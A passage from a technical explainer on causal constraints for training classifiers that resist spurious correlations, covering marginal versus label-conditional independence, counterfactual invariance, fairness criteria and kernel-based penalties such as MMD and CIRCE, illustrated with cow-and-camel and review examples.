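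| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In training, the differences in x_c exactly cancel the differences in α. The representation φ = x1 therefore satisfies the constraint, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training case correctly. In the test environment, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the positive cases, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. The representation x1 − x2 equals x_c and is correct everywhere, but it violates the constraint.

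Conditioning on E would not fix the method here, because α has only one value in each environment, which leaves no different values to compare. Mahajan and colleagues instead condition on the object, meaning the particular animal or person in the picture. Pictures of the same object have the same x_c, so their representations should be the same in every environment. This requires several pictures of each object, which a developer can create by editing images but may not find in existing records. Even then, the data do not identify X_c, since different choices of X_c can produce the same distribution.

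They also prove that if P(X_c | Y) is the same in every environment, matching within classes leads to a representation that is independent of the environment given X_c. In one of their simulations, however, several methods of this kind failed even though this condition held, because the constraint is not sufficient to rule out an unstable feature.

### No single constraint fits every case

Kaur and colleagues prove that no marginal or conditional independence among X_c, A and Y holds in all four basic cases. The table shows that neither constraint on X_c and A holds in all four. Y ⊥ A and Y ⊥ A | X_c both fail whenever A and Y have one of the three links, and X_c and Y are never independent because an arrow joins them. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with one fixed constraint will fail to find a risk-invariant predictor for some data set, even if there is only one attribute.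 This would help to explain why methods that did well on one benchmark for dataset shift often did badly on another.

A cautious developer might want to impose both constraints, but Veitch and colleagues warn that they are generally incompatible. With two labels this is easy to show. In the pasted collection, 90% of the images on grass and 10% of those on sand have the label "cow". If φ(X) satisfies the label-conditional constraint, its distribution is

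- on grass: 0.9 P(φ | "cow") + 0.1 P(φ | "camel")
- on sand: 0.1 P(φ | "cow") + 0.9 P(φ | "camel")

The marginal constraint requires these two distributions to be equal, which is possible only if P(φ | "cow") = P(φ | "camel"). The representation would then contain no information about the label. The same argument applies whenever Y has two values and A and Y are dependent.

### What the data reveal about the link

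The developer has to know which case applies, and one data set may not be enough to tell. Suppose the creator of the pasted collection had instead tossed a coin to choose the background for each of 1,800 photographs. Grass matches the label "cow" and sand matches "camel", so the expected number of matches is 900. The creator then keeps every match but only one mismatch in nine, which leaves 900 matches and 100 mismatches. The background then matches the label in 90% of the remaining photographs, regardless of the animal's shape.

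This is exactly the joint distribution of shape, label and background that pasting by label produced. The pixels depend only on shape and background, so their distribution is the same too. No test on this data set, however large, can determine whether Y caused A or selection linked them. Both explanations lead to the same label-conditional constraint, but they imply different things about other data, since the unfiltered photographs have matching backgrounds only half the time.

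Data from several environments can sometimes distinguish the cases. Kaur and colleagues give a test for this, assuming that X_c does not vary with E, that all attributes are recorded, and that all attributes linked to the label have the same kind of link.

1. If Y is independent of E given A, the link comes from selection.
2. Otherwise, if X is independent of E given A and Y, Y causes A.
3. Otherwise, A and Y have a hidden common cause.

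Step 1 works because conditioning on A blocks the path Y → S ← A ← E, whereas if Y causes A, conditioning on A opens the collider path Y → A ← E. But the filter must be the same in every environment. If it differs, E has an arrow into S, and the path Y → S ← E is open. The test then continues to step 2, and the result is wrongly that Y causes A. This mistake doesn't lead to the wrong constraint, because the label-conditional one is correct in both cases.

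If X_c also varies with E, the data cannot distinguish the three links, and the developer has to choose between them based on how people collected the data. Kaur and her co-authors argue that this is easier than drawing a full causal graph. In Waterbirds, the creators chose the background by the type of bird, so Y causes A. In a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, Kaur and her co-authors treat the hospital as unrelated to the label, because hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph the slides.

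The classification is less certain for satellite images labelled by land use. They describe the region as confounded with the label, because some combinations of region and land use are over-represented for ease of collection. They rule out selection on the grounds that nobody chose the images by their labels. But if ease of collection depended on land use as well as region, the over-representation would be selection, and the label-conditional constraint would replace the marginal one. A short description of the data set may not show whether it did.

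### Are the constraints necessary?

The claim that a fixed constraint must fail on some data sets relies on a theorem by Kaur and colleagues whose proof has a gap. The theorem states that a predictor cannot be risk-invariant if it violates an independence that X_c satisfies.

The argument starts with a predictor that violates such an independence and must therefore depend on A. It then takes two distributions with the same P(X_c, Y) but a different P(A | Y). The claim is that the part of the prediction that depends on A has a different relation to Y in each, so the two risks differ. But risk is an average, and different distributions can have the same average.

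The pasted collection provides a counterexample. Consider a model that reads shape and background perfectly and gives the following probabilities of the label "cow".

| Background | Cow shape | Camel shape | Average loss if label is "cow" | Average loss if label is "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sand | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The model's predictions are underconfident on grass and overconfident on sand, and the loss is the same on both. (The value 0.962 is rounded; a nearby value makes the losses exactly equal.) Its risk is therefore 0.36 under every pasting rule. But its output reveals the background, so it violates the label-conditional constraint, and the theorem is false as stated.

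A weaker version is true and is enough for most purposes. Suppose that P(X_c, Y) is the same throughout the family of distributions, that the model can read X_c from the image, and that the family includes a distribution in which A is independent of X_c and Y and every combination of shape and background occurs. In that distribution, the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known, so P(Y | X_c) is the unique predictor with the lowest cross-entropy. Its risk is the same across the family because P(X_c, Y) does not change. Any other risk-invariant predictor has a higher risk in this distribution, and hence in all of them. The *optimal* risk-invariant predictor therefore depends only on X_c and satisfies every independence that X_c satisfies. The counterexample is consistent with this result, since its loss of 0.36 is higher than the shape-only model's 0.33.

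The requirement that P(X_c, Y) stays the same is a real restriction in two of the four cases. With a hidden common cause U, the theorem's assumption that X_c contains all the parents of Y is false, because U is also a parent. The argument still works if only the effect of U on A changes, as when the Farm and Desert pictures swap backgrounds. But if the share of Farm pictures falls from 50% to 20%, so does the probability that a camel has the label "cow", and even a model that uses only shape becomes unreliable.

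Veitch and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that X_c and U make additive contributions to Y and by considering only shifts that leave P(Y) unchanged. Together these assumptions keep the average label the same at each value of X_c. In the album example, the contributions are not additive because the album affects the label of a camel but not of a cow.

Selection can also change P(Y | X_c). Suppose the creator starts again from the backgrounds chosen by coin toss and keeps every image labelled "cow" on grass, but only one in nine of the others. Among the images kept, the probability of the label "cow" rises from 0.90 to 0.98 for a cow shape and from 0.10 to 0.36 for a camel shape. Kaur and colleagues' theorem applies to selection only if X_c determines the label completely, or if whatever else affects the label is independent of what drives the selection. The annotators' mistakes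 violate this condition here, because a camel mislabelled "cow" is more likely to stay in the data than one labelled correctly.

The filter that kept matches and one in nine mismatches causes no such problem. It keeps five ninths of the images with each label, so it does not favour mistakes. More generally, selection on Y and A leaves P(X_c | Y) unchanged, because Y blocks the path from X_c to S. If the share of each label is also the same in every sample, as Veitch and colleagues assume, so is P(X_c, Y). A developer can check the label shares directly.

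### Independence and counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues derived the constraints for a hidden common cause and for selection before Kaur and her co-authors did, but with a different goal. They wanted *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the prediction for a case would not change if its value of A had been different. For example, changing the background behind a particular cow should not change its predicted label. They proved that a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the marginal constraint if A and Y have a hidden common cause. They also proved that, under an additional condition, it satisfies the label-conditional constraint if selection links A and Y. If the label causes the input, however, the label-conditional constraint applies in both cases.

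A model can satisfy the independences without being counterfactually invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that satisfying them puts no lower limit on the share of cases whose prediction would stay the same if the attribute changed. Suppose a model predicts "cow" for half of the images on grass and half of those on sand. It may be ignoring the background, or it may predict "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand for half of the animals and the reverse for the other half, so that changing the background would change every prediction. The observed predictions and backgrounds have the same joint distribution in both cases, because each animal appears on only one background.

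A predictor can be useful and risk-invariant without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose that the animal's head and legs each match the label in 80% of images, with errors that are independent given the label. A model that uses the head on grass and the legs on sand is right 80% of the time on both backgrounds. In the pasted collection, it satisfies the label-conditional constraint, and its risk does not depend on the pasting rule. But the head and legs disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of images, and for those animals, swapping grass and sand would change the prediction.

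Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are functions of variables that A does not affect. If the background can affect every pixel, only a constant prediction is counterfactually invariant. As in the argument for faithfulness, "almost all" allows exceptions that require exact coincidences. The photo example is one of these exceptions because it assumes that a model can recover the shape from the pixels without error.

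## How the direction between input and label changes the constraint

In the photo example, the annotator looks at the animal and then chooses a label, so the features cause the label. In many other data sets, the label comes first. Veitch and colleagues compare two tasks that use reviews. In the first, discussed earlier, a model predicts how many readers voted a product review "helpful" after reading it. This is *causal prediction*, because the model predicts an effect from its cause. In the second, a model predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the text the reviewer wrote to explain it. This is *anti-causal prediction*, because the rating is a cause of the text.

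The attribute A is the reviewer's sentiment in the first task and the film's genre in the second. In both tasks, a hidden variable may cause A and the label, but the resulting constraint differs.

### Three parts of the input

Nobody can list everything in a text that might influence a reader's vote. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the input only by its causal relations to A and Y:

- X_free is the part that A does not affect.
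- X_attr is the part that A affects but that has no direct causal link with Y.
- X_both is the part with causal links to both.

In a film review, general words of praise might belong to X_free and the word "horror" to X_attr. The name "Adam Sandler" would belong to X_both if he tends to appear in good comedies but bad films of other genres. The photo example has no X_both, and its X_free is the animal's shape.

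The arrows in the two directions are

causal: X_free → Y, A → X_attr, A → X_both → Y

anti-causal: Y → X_free, A → X_attr, Y → X_both ← A

A model whose predictions should not depend on A can use only X_free, so we need to know what separates X_free from A.

### Deriving the constraint in each direction

Suppose first that a hidden variable U causes both Y and A. In the causal direction, the marginal constraint is correct, as before, because Y is a collider on both paths between X_free and A: X_free → Y ← U → A and X_free → Y ← X_both ← A. In the anti-causal graph, the first path becomes X_free ← Y ← U → A. Y is now the middle of a chain, so the path is open unless we condition on Y, and the label-conditional constraint is correct.

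The anti-causal result holds however A and Y are linked, whether through hidden common causes, selection, or both. The only arrow that touches X_free comes from Y, so Y is never a collider on a path from X_free to A, and conditioning on Y blocks every such path.

Selection is harder to handle in the causal direction. Conditioning on Y blocks the path X_free → Y → S ← A but leaves X_free → Y ← X_both ← A open, so the label-conditional constraint is correct only if there is no X_both.

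| Link between A and Y | Causal direction | Anti-causal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | marginal | label-conditional |
| Selection on both | label-conditional, if there is no X_both | label-conditional |
| Hidden common cause and selection | none | label-conditional |

For a numerical example of the anti-causal case, suppose that half of the reviewers are fans of romantic comedies and half are fans of horror, and that the first group gives higher ratings. Let U = 1 for a romantic-comedy fan, A = 1 for a romantic comedy, Y = 1 for a high rating and X_free = 1 for a review with words of praise. U determines A and Y, and Y determines X_free, each with a 10% error rate. Then

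P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(X_free=1 | A=1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

For horror films the second probability is 0.244, so praise and genre are dependent. But in every genre, 90% of reviews with a high rating contain praise.

For the causal case, let U = 1 if the product is a book, A = 1 if the review is positive, and X_free = 1 if the review is detailed. Half of the reviews are about books, and half are detailed, independently of the product. A again differs from U with probability 10%. A review has a 90% chance of being voted helpful if it is detailed or about a book, and a 10% chance otherwise.

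| Probability that X_free = 1 | Causal (product reviews) | Anti-causal (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| given A = 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| given A = 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| given A = 1 and Y = 1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| given A = 0 and Y = 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The wrong constraint can make a model more dependent on the attribute. Suppose a developer imposes the marginal constraint on the film reviews and wants the model to predict a high rating for half of each genre. More than half of the romantic comedies are praised, but fewer than half of the horror films are. To meet the target, the model could predict a high rating for only 66% of the praised romantic comedies, but for all the praised horror films and 34% of the other horror films. It would then treat the same praise differently depending on the genre. Veitch and colleagues saw this kind of sensitivity increase in one of their text-classification experiments.

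### Deciding which direction applies

The direction between input and label is clear for some language tasks, such as translation and summarisation. But *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) points out that one can often frame a task either way. The writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text. The constraint depends on how the labels in the data set came about.

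Sometimes both descriptions are true, and then both constraints may be wrong. Suppose the film reviewers' own ratings R are lost, and annotators assign new labels Y by reading the reviews. The graph now contains R → X_free → Y and the path X_free ← R ← U → A. Conditioning on Y doesn't block this path because Y is not on it. If the annotators judge by praise alone and make errors 10% of the time, then 97% of the romantic comedy reviews they label "high" contain praise, compared with 74% of the horror film reviews they label "high". To block the path, the developer would need to recover R or U.

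If selection is the only link between A and Y and there is no X_both, both directions lead to the same constraint, so the developer does not have to choose between them.

### Counterfactual invariance and purely spurious associations

Let X(a) be the input that a case would have had if A had been a. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) for all values a and a'

except perhaps in a set of cases with probability zero. Veitch and colleagues prove that, at least if A is discrete, one can define X_free so that f is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of X_free. Such a predictor satisfies every independence that X_free does, which gives the constraints in the first table.

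Fawkes and Evans derive the independences for any causal graph without dividing up the input. They use a *valid adjustment set*, a set of variables C that blocks every path between A and f(X) except the directed paths from A to f(X), and contains no descendants of the variables along those directed paths. Among cases with the same C, those with A = a then have the same distribution of predictions as the others would have had if their A had been a. If changing A never changes a prediction, the two groups must have the same distribution of predictions, so f(X) ⊥ A | C. In ordinary photographs of cows and camels, the region R is such a set, so an invariant predictor must be independent of the background given the region, which agrees with the earlier reading of the graph.

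Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and A *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | X_free, A

Once we know the attribute and the unaffected part of the input, the rest contains no further information about the label. The paper uses this condition, instead of the absence of X_both, for selection in the causal direction.

It is slightly too weak for that purpose. Suppose reviewers write "I recommend this" exactly when their sentiment is positive, and readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or contains a recommendation. Half of the reviews are detailed, and half are positive, independently of detail. Sentiment and detail together determine the vote, so the association counts as purely spurious. But among the helpful reviews, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed, so the label-conditional constraint is wrong. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which restates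 the results, also requires that changing A would not change Y. This excludes the example, because sentiment affects the vote through the recommendation.

### When the invariant predictor carries over to new data

Veitch and colleagues consider new domains that have the same causal graph and the same P(Y) as the training data, but may differ in the distribution of U or the selection rule. They prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all invariant predictors in each of these domains if one of the following conditions holds.

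- The direction is anti-causal.
- The direction is causal, there is selection but no hidden common cause, and the association is purely spurious.
- The direction is causal, there is a hidden common cause but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and X_free and U make additive contributions to Y.

The anti-causal case needs the fewest assumptions because, by Bayes' rule, P(y | x_free) is proportional to P(x_free | y)P(y). P(x_free | y) is the same in every domain because Y separates X_free from U and S, and P(y) is the same by assumption, so P(y | x_free) is also the same in every domain.

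In the film example, P(high rating | praise) is therefore 0.9 in every such domain. A model that also used the genre would give a praised romantic comedy a probability of 0.98 and a praised horror film 0.66. If a new selection rule reversed the link between genre and rating, the correct values for the two genres would swap.

P(Y) must stay the same. If only 10% of the ratings on another site were high, P(high rating | praise) would fall to 0.5. This is ordinary label shift, and the usual correction applies.

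The invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, invariant or not, if the association is purely spurious in a slightly stronger sense and every value of A in the data occurs with more than one label. Under these conditions, a model that does better by using A in one domain does worse in another where the association is reversed. For instance, a model that predicts film ratings from genre alone has a cross-entropy loss of 0.47 on the training data, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. When the association is reversed, the model's loss rises to 1.44.

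Counterfactual invariance can make predictions worse if there is an X_both. Suppose the only informative words in a film review are "laughed out loud", and reviewers write them exactly when the film is a comedy and their rating is high. Genre affects whether these words appear, so an invariant predictor must ignore them and make a constant prediction. If half of the ratings are high, a model that gives a high rating 100% probability when the words appear and 50% otherwise is never worse than the constant prediction, and is better whenever such reviews occur.

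Veitch and colleagues present an example of this form to show that the invariant predictor need not be worst-case optimal. However, the two models tie in the worst case, a domain without any highly rated comedies. Their causal example is more convincing. If A determines a feature and that feature determines the label, a model that uses the feature makes no mistakes in any domain, while the invariant predictor is still a constant. The graph doesn't determine whether the model should be allowed to use such a feature, so the developer has to decide.

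### Why independence does not establish invariance

Veitch and colleagues hope that training a model to satisfy the independences will bring it closer to counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans object that satisfying the independences doesn't guarantee any minimum level of invariance.

Their example has only two variables, a binary attribute A and a binary outcome that depends on A. Here, the outcome is the model's prediction. Each case must respond to A in one of four ways. The table shows two possible populations.

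| Response to A | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| same as A | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| opposite of A | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

If the type of response is independent of A, the two populations give the same observed data, as in the photo example, but changing A would change no predictions in population 1 and every prediction in population 2. In mixtures of the two populations, the share of predictions that would change can take any value in between. Adding variables that are independent of A and the type of response does not narrow this range, because the mixtures would still satisfy the same independences.

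Real text can behave like population 2. Eisenstein analyses sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", in which both the adjective and a negation affect the sentiment. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. A perfect sentiment classifier labels as positive half of the sentences with a negation and half of those without. Its predictions are therefore independent of negation, even though adding or removing "not" reverses every one of them, as it should. A test of independence could not distinguish this classifier from one that is completely insensitive to negation.

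Independence alone gives no bound, but Fawkes and Evans's formula for this example gives one if we also know how often the model gives each answer. A model that predicts 1 for a share q of the cases at both values of A must keep the same prediction in at least |1 − 2q| of them when A changes. For a filter that flags 10% of messages, that is 80%. This bound comes from the rarity of one answer and doesn't require independence. If the filter flagged 10% of the messages at one value of A and 20% at the other, which violates independence, at least 70% of its predictions would still stay the same.

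Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, those with exact counterfactual invariance have probability zero if we draw the parameters at random. This does not show that nearly invariant models are rare.

We observe each case with only one value of A, but a developer who can construct X(a), for example by replacing one actor's name with another's, can still compare the two predictions directly. Otherwise, the developer needs stronger assumptions. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for a weaker kind of invariance, which compares distributions of predictions instead of individual predictions. It assumes that the causal graph is known and that the recorded variables reveal the values of certain hidden influences.

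Their condition is also strict. In their main example, the model's inputs are A and two other groups of variables, L and C, and the prediction must be independent of both A and L given C. A deterministic model can meet this condition only by making its prediction without using A or L. This is close to the simplest way of ensuring invariance, which is to use only variables that A does not affect.

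### What the constraint still guarantees

Satisfying the right constraint guarantees invariance at the group level. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a valid adjustment set C, f(X) ⊥ A | C holds exactly when changing A leaves the distribution of predictions given C the same. In the film example with a hidden common cause, the rating is such a set. If a model satisfies the label-conditional constraint, changing the genre of all the films with a given rating would leave the share of positive predictions the same, although individual predictions might change. *DISCO* (2025) has a similar result for its own causal model, in which making the prediction independent of the other attributes given the label removes the indirect and spurious effects in the relation between label and prediction.

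The label-conditional constraint also protects a model's overall performance. We can write the risk as

sum over y of P(y) × [sum over a of P(a | y) × E[ℓ(f(X), y) | y, a]]

If f(X) is independent of A given Y, the expected loss in this formula is the same for every a, so the weights P(a | y) make no difference. The risk therefore stays the same when P(A | Y) changes but P(Y) and P(X | Y, A) do not. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* makes essentially this argument for data from several sources, where the source plays the role of A. The argument requires only the independence, so it also applies to population 2.

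The marginal constraint gives a narrower guarantee. Suppose the direction is causal, there is no X_both, and X_free and a hidden common cause U contribute additively to Y. A prediction that is independent of A is then also independent of U, however strong the link between U and A. With squared error, the risk stays the same if that link changes but P(U) and P(A) do not. If P(A) changes, a model that uses X_free differently for different values of A may become more or less accurate.

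### The connection to fairness

If A is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction with a different value of A. The marginal constraint on predictions is *demographic parity*, under which every group has the same distribution of predictions. The label-conditional constraint is *equalized odds*, which for a yes-or-no prediction means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Veitch and colleagues point out that whether counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity or equalized odds therefore depends on the causal graph.

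Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out three cases in the causal direction.

1. Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one. The path is X_free → crime → recorded crime ← A. The label is the recorded crime, a collider, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.
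2. A data set contains only patients with laboratory results, and both disease and socio-economic status affect who gets tested. The path is X_free → Y → S ← A, which implies equalized odds.
3. A bank has data only on its customers, and both their financial records and a protected attribute affect who becomes one. The path is X_free → S ← A. Y is not on it, so neither criterion follows. But X_free separates Y from A, which suggests a third criterion, *calibration*. It requires Y ⊥ A | f(X), so that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group.

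Anthis and Veitch go further and state that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to the matching criterion in each case. Their proof assumes faithfulness for A, Y and f(X), which rules out predictors like the one in population 2. This assumption is hard to justify for a model trained to satisfy the criterion, because training adjusts the parameters to produce the independence.

The third equivalence also fails in the other direction without faithfulness. A constant prediction is counterfactually fair but not calibrated, because Y and A are dependent among the bank's customers. The best prediction from X_free, P(Y = 1 | X_free), is both fair and calibrated.

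Anthis and Veitch tested the three cases on census data about income, adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor averaged a standard model's predictions over both values of the attribute. Its results for the two groups differed by at most 0.004 on the criterion that matched each case, and by between 0.08 and 0.82 on the other criteria. With selection on the label, it was less accurate than the standard model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%). So a predictor that loses accuracy on biased data need not lose accuracy in the population of interest. The experiment checked that a fair predictor satisfies the matching criterion, but did not test whether every predictor that satisfies it is fair.

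Some work claims that counterfactual fairness is generally equivalent to demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) attributes two results to Rosenblatt and Witter: every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and every algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be modified to be counterfactually fair. The second result does not establish equivalence, because an algorithm may be counterfactually unfair before it is modified. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence for much the same reason as Fawkes and Evans. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

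*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in its graph of university admissions, if there is no hidden common cause. Under that condition, a violation of parity in observed data is evidence that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, but parity alone does not establish that it is.

All these results also depend on what it would mean for a person's A to be different. Anthis and Veitch ask what the counterfactual is for a Black defendant named Bob. He might have had White parents, or his parents might have had White parents, and in either case he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. The answer determines which parts of his record belong to X_free. If a change of race at birth could affect his schooling, jobs, address and arrests, almost nothing in his record belongs to X_free. Fawkes and Evans show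 for discrete models that if A affects every input, a counterfactually fair prediction almost always has to be the same for everyone.

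## Training a model to satisfy the constraint

Neural networks learn by adjusting their weights in small steps to lower an average loss. To impose an independence, a developer adds a penalty to that loss:

total = loss + λ × dependence

The dependence term measures how far the model is from satisfying the constraint. The developer chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Each training step uses only a *batch*, a small random sample of the training data, so the developer needs a measure of dependence that works with a few dozen cases. The training data must include the attribute A, but the finished model needs only the input X.

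### Maximum mean discrepancy

A penalty can measure how far the distribution of φ(X) on grass is from its distribution on sand. For this, Veitch and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which starts from a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two representations u and v. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

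It equals 1 if u = v and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Let P be the distribution of φ(X) on grass and Q its distribution on sand, with u and u' drawn independently from P, and v and v' from Q. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u')] + E[k(v, v')] − 2 E[k(u, v)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two groups' distributions, P and Q, are identical.

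For example, suppose φ(X) is a single number that is −1 or 1 equally often on grass and always 0 on sand. Both distributions have mean 0, but they differ. With σ = 1, the similarity of two points is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The average similarity is 0.57 within the grass group, 1 within the sand group and 0.61 between them, so MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 1.22 = 0.35.

With σ = 10, the same two groups have an MMD² of only 0.00007. When the bandwidth is much larger than the distances between points, MMD² is roughly the squared difference of the means divided by σ², and other differences between the groups barely affect it. Kaur and colleagues tried several bandwidths, while Veitch and colleagues fixed theirs at 10.

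### The marginal and label-conditional penalties

For a two-valued attribute and label, Veitch and colleagues use these penalties:

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | A=0), P(f(X) | A=1))

label-conditional = sum over y of MMD(P(f(X) | A=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | A=1, Y=y))

The next table applies them to the pasted collection of cows and camels, using MMD² with σ = 1. Each representation is either 0 or 1, so MMD² is 0.79 times the squared difference between the two groups' shares of 1s. For shape, these shares are 82% on grass and 18% on sand.

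| Representation | Marginal penalty | Label-conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.32 | 0 |
| background | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| constant | 0 | 0 |

The label-conditional penalty, which is correct here, leaves shape alone and penalises background. The marginal penalty discourages the model from using either.

If an attribute has more than two values, Kaur and colleagues add up the MMD over all pairs of values. If the constraint also conditions on the environment, they compute this sum within each environment. Each attribute has its own penalty and can have its own λ. For a continuous attribute such as the length of a text, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) divides the range into bins and compares every pair, so ten bins require 45 comparisons.

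The penalty can apply to an inner layer of the network or to its output. Training can reduce a penalty on an inner layer by shrinking the representation and enlarging the weights that follow. If the background is encoded as 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, MMD² falls from 0.79 to 0.01, but the representation still contains the same information about the background. The output is harder to shrink because the loss depends on its scale. Kaur and colleagues found that penalising the output scores gave better accuracy, and Veitch and colleagues penalised the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

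### What common algorithms enforce

*Adversarial* training replaces the kernel with a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from φ(X) while the first network learns to make those predictions fail. If φ(X) is independent of the attribute, no adversary can do better than guess. In the pasted collection, an adversary given the shape predicts the background correctly 82% of the time, so the model would have to discard shape to prevent this. If the adversary also receives the label, it is right 90% of the time with or without the shape, so the model can keep the shape.

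The adversary may miss some of the dependence, and the two networks can be hard to train together. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial method DANN had seven settings to search, compared with two for MMD.

Another option is to match the covariances of the features, as CORAL does. This is simpler, but distributions with the same covariances can still differ. For instance, a variable that is −1 or 1 equally often has the same variance as a standard normal variable.

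*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar weakness in a penalty on the covariance between two parts of a representation. The task was to predict what stem cells from the rectum would look like in another part of the intestine. With λ = 10, the MMD between the predicted and real cells was still 96% of the MMD between the unedited and real cells. Adding a kernel penalty reduced this to 41%. The comparison used only one cell type, from 14 donors.

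Most algorithms for dataset shift compare environments instead of values of a recorded attribute. Kaur and colleagues classify them by the constraint they enforce.

| Constraint | Algorithm | What it tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| φ(X) ⊥ E | MMD | the same average kernel features of φ(X) in every environment |
| φ(X) ⊥ E | CORAL | the same covariances of φ(X) in every environment |
| φ(X) ⊥ E | DANN | an adversary cannot predict E from φ(X) |
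| φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | C-MMD, CDANN | the same as MMD and DANN, but within each label |
| Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | IRM (invariant risk minimization) | the same mean of Y given φ(X) in every environment |
| Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | VREx | a similar loss in every environment |

### Continuous labels and attributes

For a continuous attribute, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) avoids the need for bins. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, estimate it from n cases as

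HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

where K contains the similarities between the cases' representations, L contains those between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large if cases with similar representations also tend to have similar attributes. With suitable kernels, its true value is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Conditioning on a continuous label is harder because few cases share a label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure called CIRCE for this problem.

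1. Before training, use separate data to fit a regression that predicts the kernel features ψ(A) of the attribute from the label.
2. For each training case, subtract the prediction from ψ(A). The remainder is the part of the attribute that the label does not predict.
3. During training, penalise the covariance between the kernel features of φ(X) and the product of this remainder with the kernel features of Y.

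With sufficiently rich kernels, CIRCE is zero exactly when φ(X) ⊥ A | Y. Its regression does not involve φ(X), so it needs to be fitted only once. HSCIC, an earlier kernel measure that Quinzan and colleagues used, needs three regressions, and two of them must be refitted in every batch because φ(X) keeps changing.

CIRCE uses features of A because a measure that uses only the remainder of A can miss dependence. In one test, the model had to predict an object's vertical position Y in an image. The attribute A was random and symmetric around zero, and the object's horizontal position was Y + αA², for a small constant α. Since A and −A give the same horizontal position, it is uncorrelated with A despite depending on it. GCM, which uses only the remainder of A, therefore did poorly when the link between the two positions disappeared, while CIRCE did best. When the relation was linear, GCM did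 about as well as CIRCE.

HSCIC failed completely on synthetic data with a 20-dimensional label, but CIRCE had only a small advantage over it on photographs of faces. CIRCE also depends on the quality of its regression. Even under favourable conditions, the regression's contribution to the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of separate cases, so halving that contribution takes 16 times as many cases.

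### Too few cases in a batch

Suppose there are two equally common labels and the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of cases. A batch of 64 has on average 32 cases with each label, and only 1.6 of those 32 are in the minority cell, where the attribute disagrees with the label. The label-conditional penalty compares these 1.6 cases with the other 30.4. A given minority cell is empty in about 20% of batches. Only about 22% of batches have at least two cases in both minority cells, which is the minimum for estimating the similarity within each.

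Small cells also bias the simplest estimate of MMD², which includes the similarity of each case to itself. With n cases in one cell and m in the other, its expected value when the two distributions are equal is

(1/n + 1/m) × (1 − average similarity of two different cases)

The bias is about 0.10 when two cases are compared with 30 and the representation is 0 or 1 equally often. The network can reduce it by making all its representations more alike, so the bias pushes the model towards a constant. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy.

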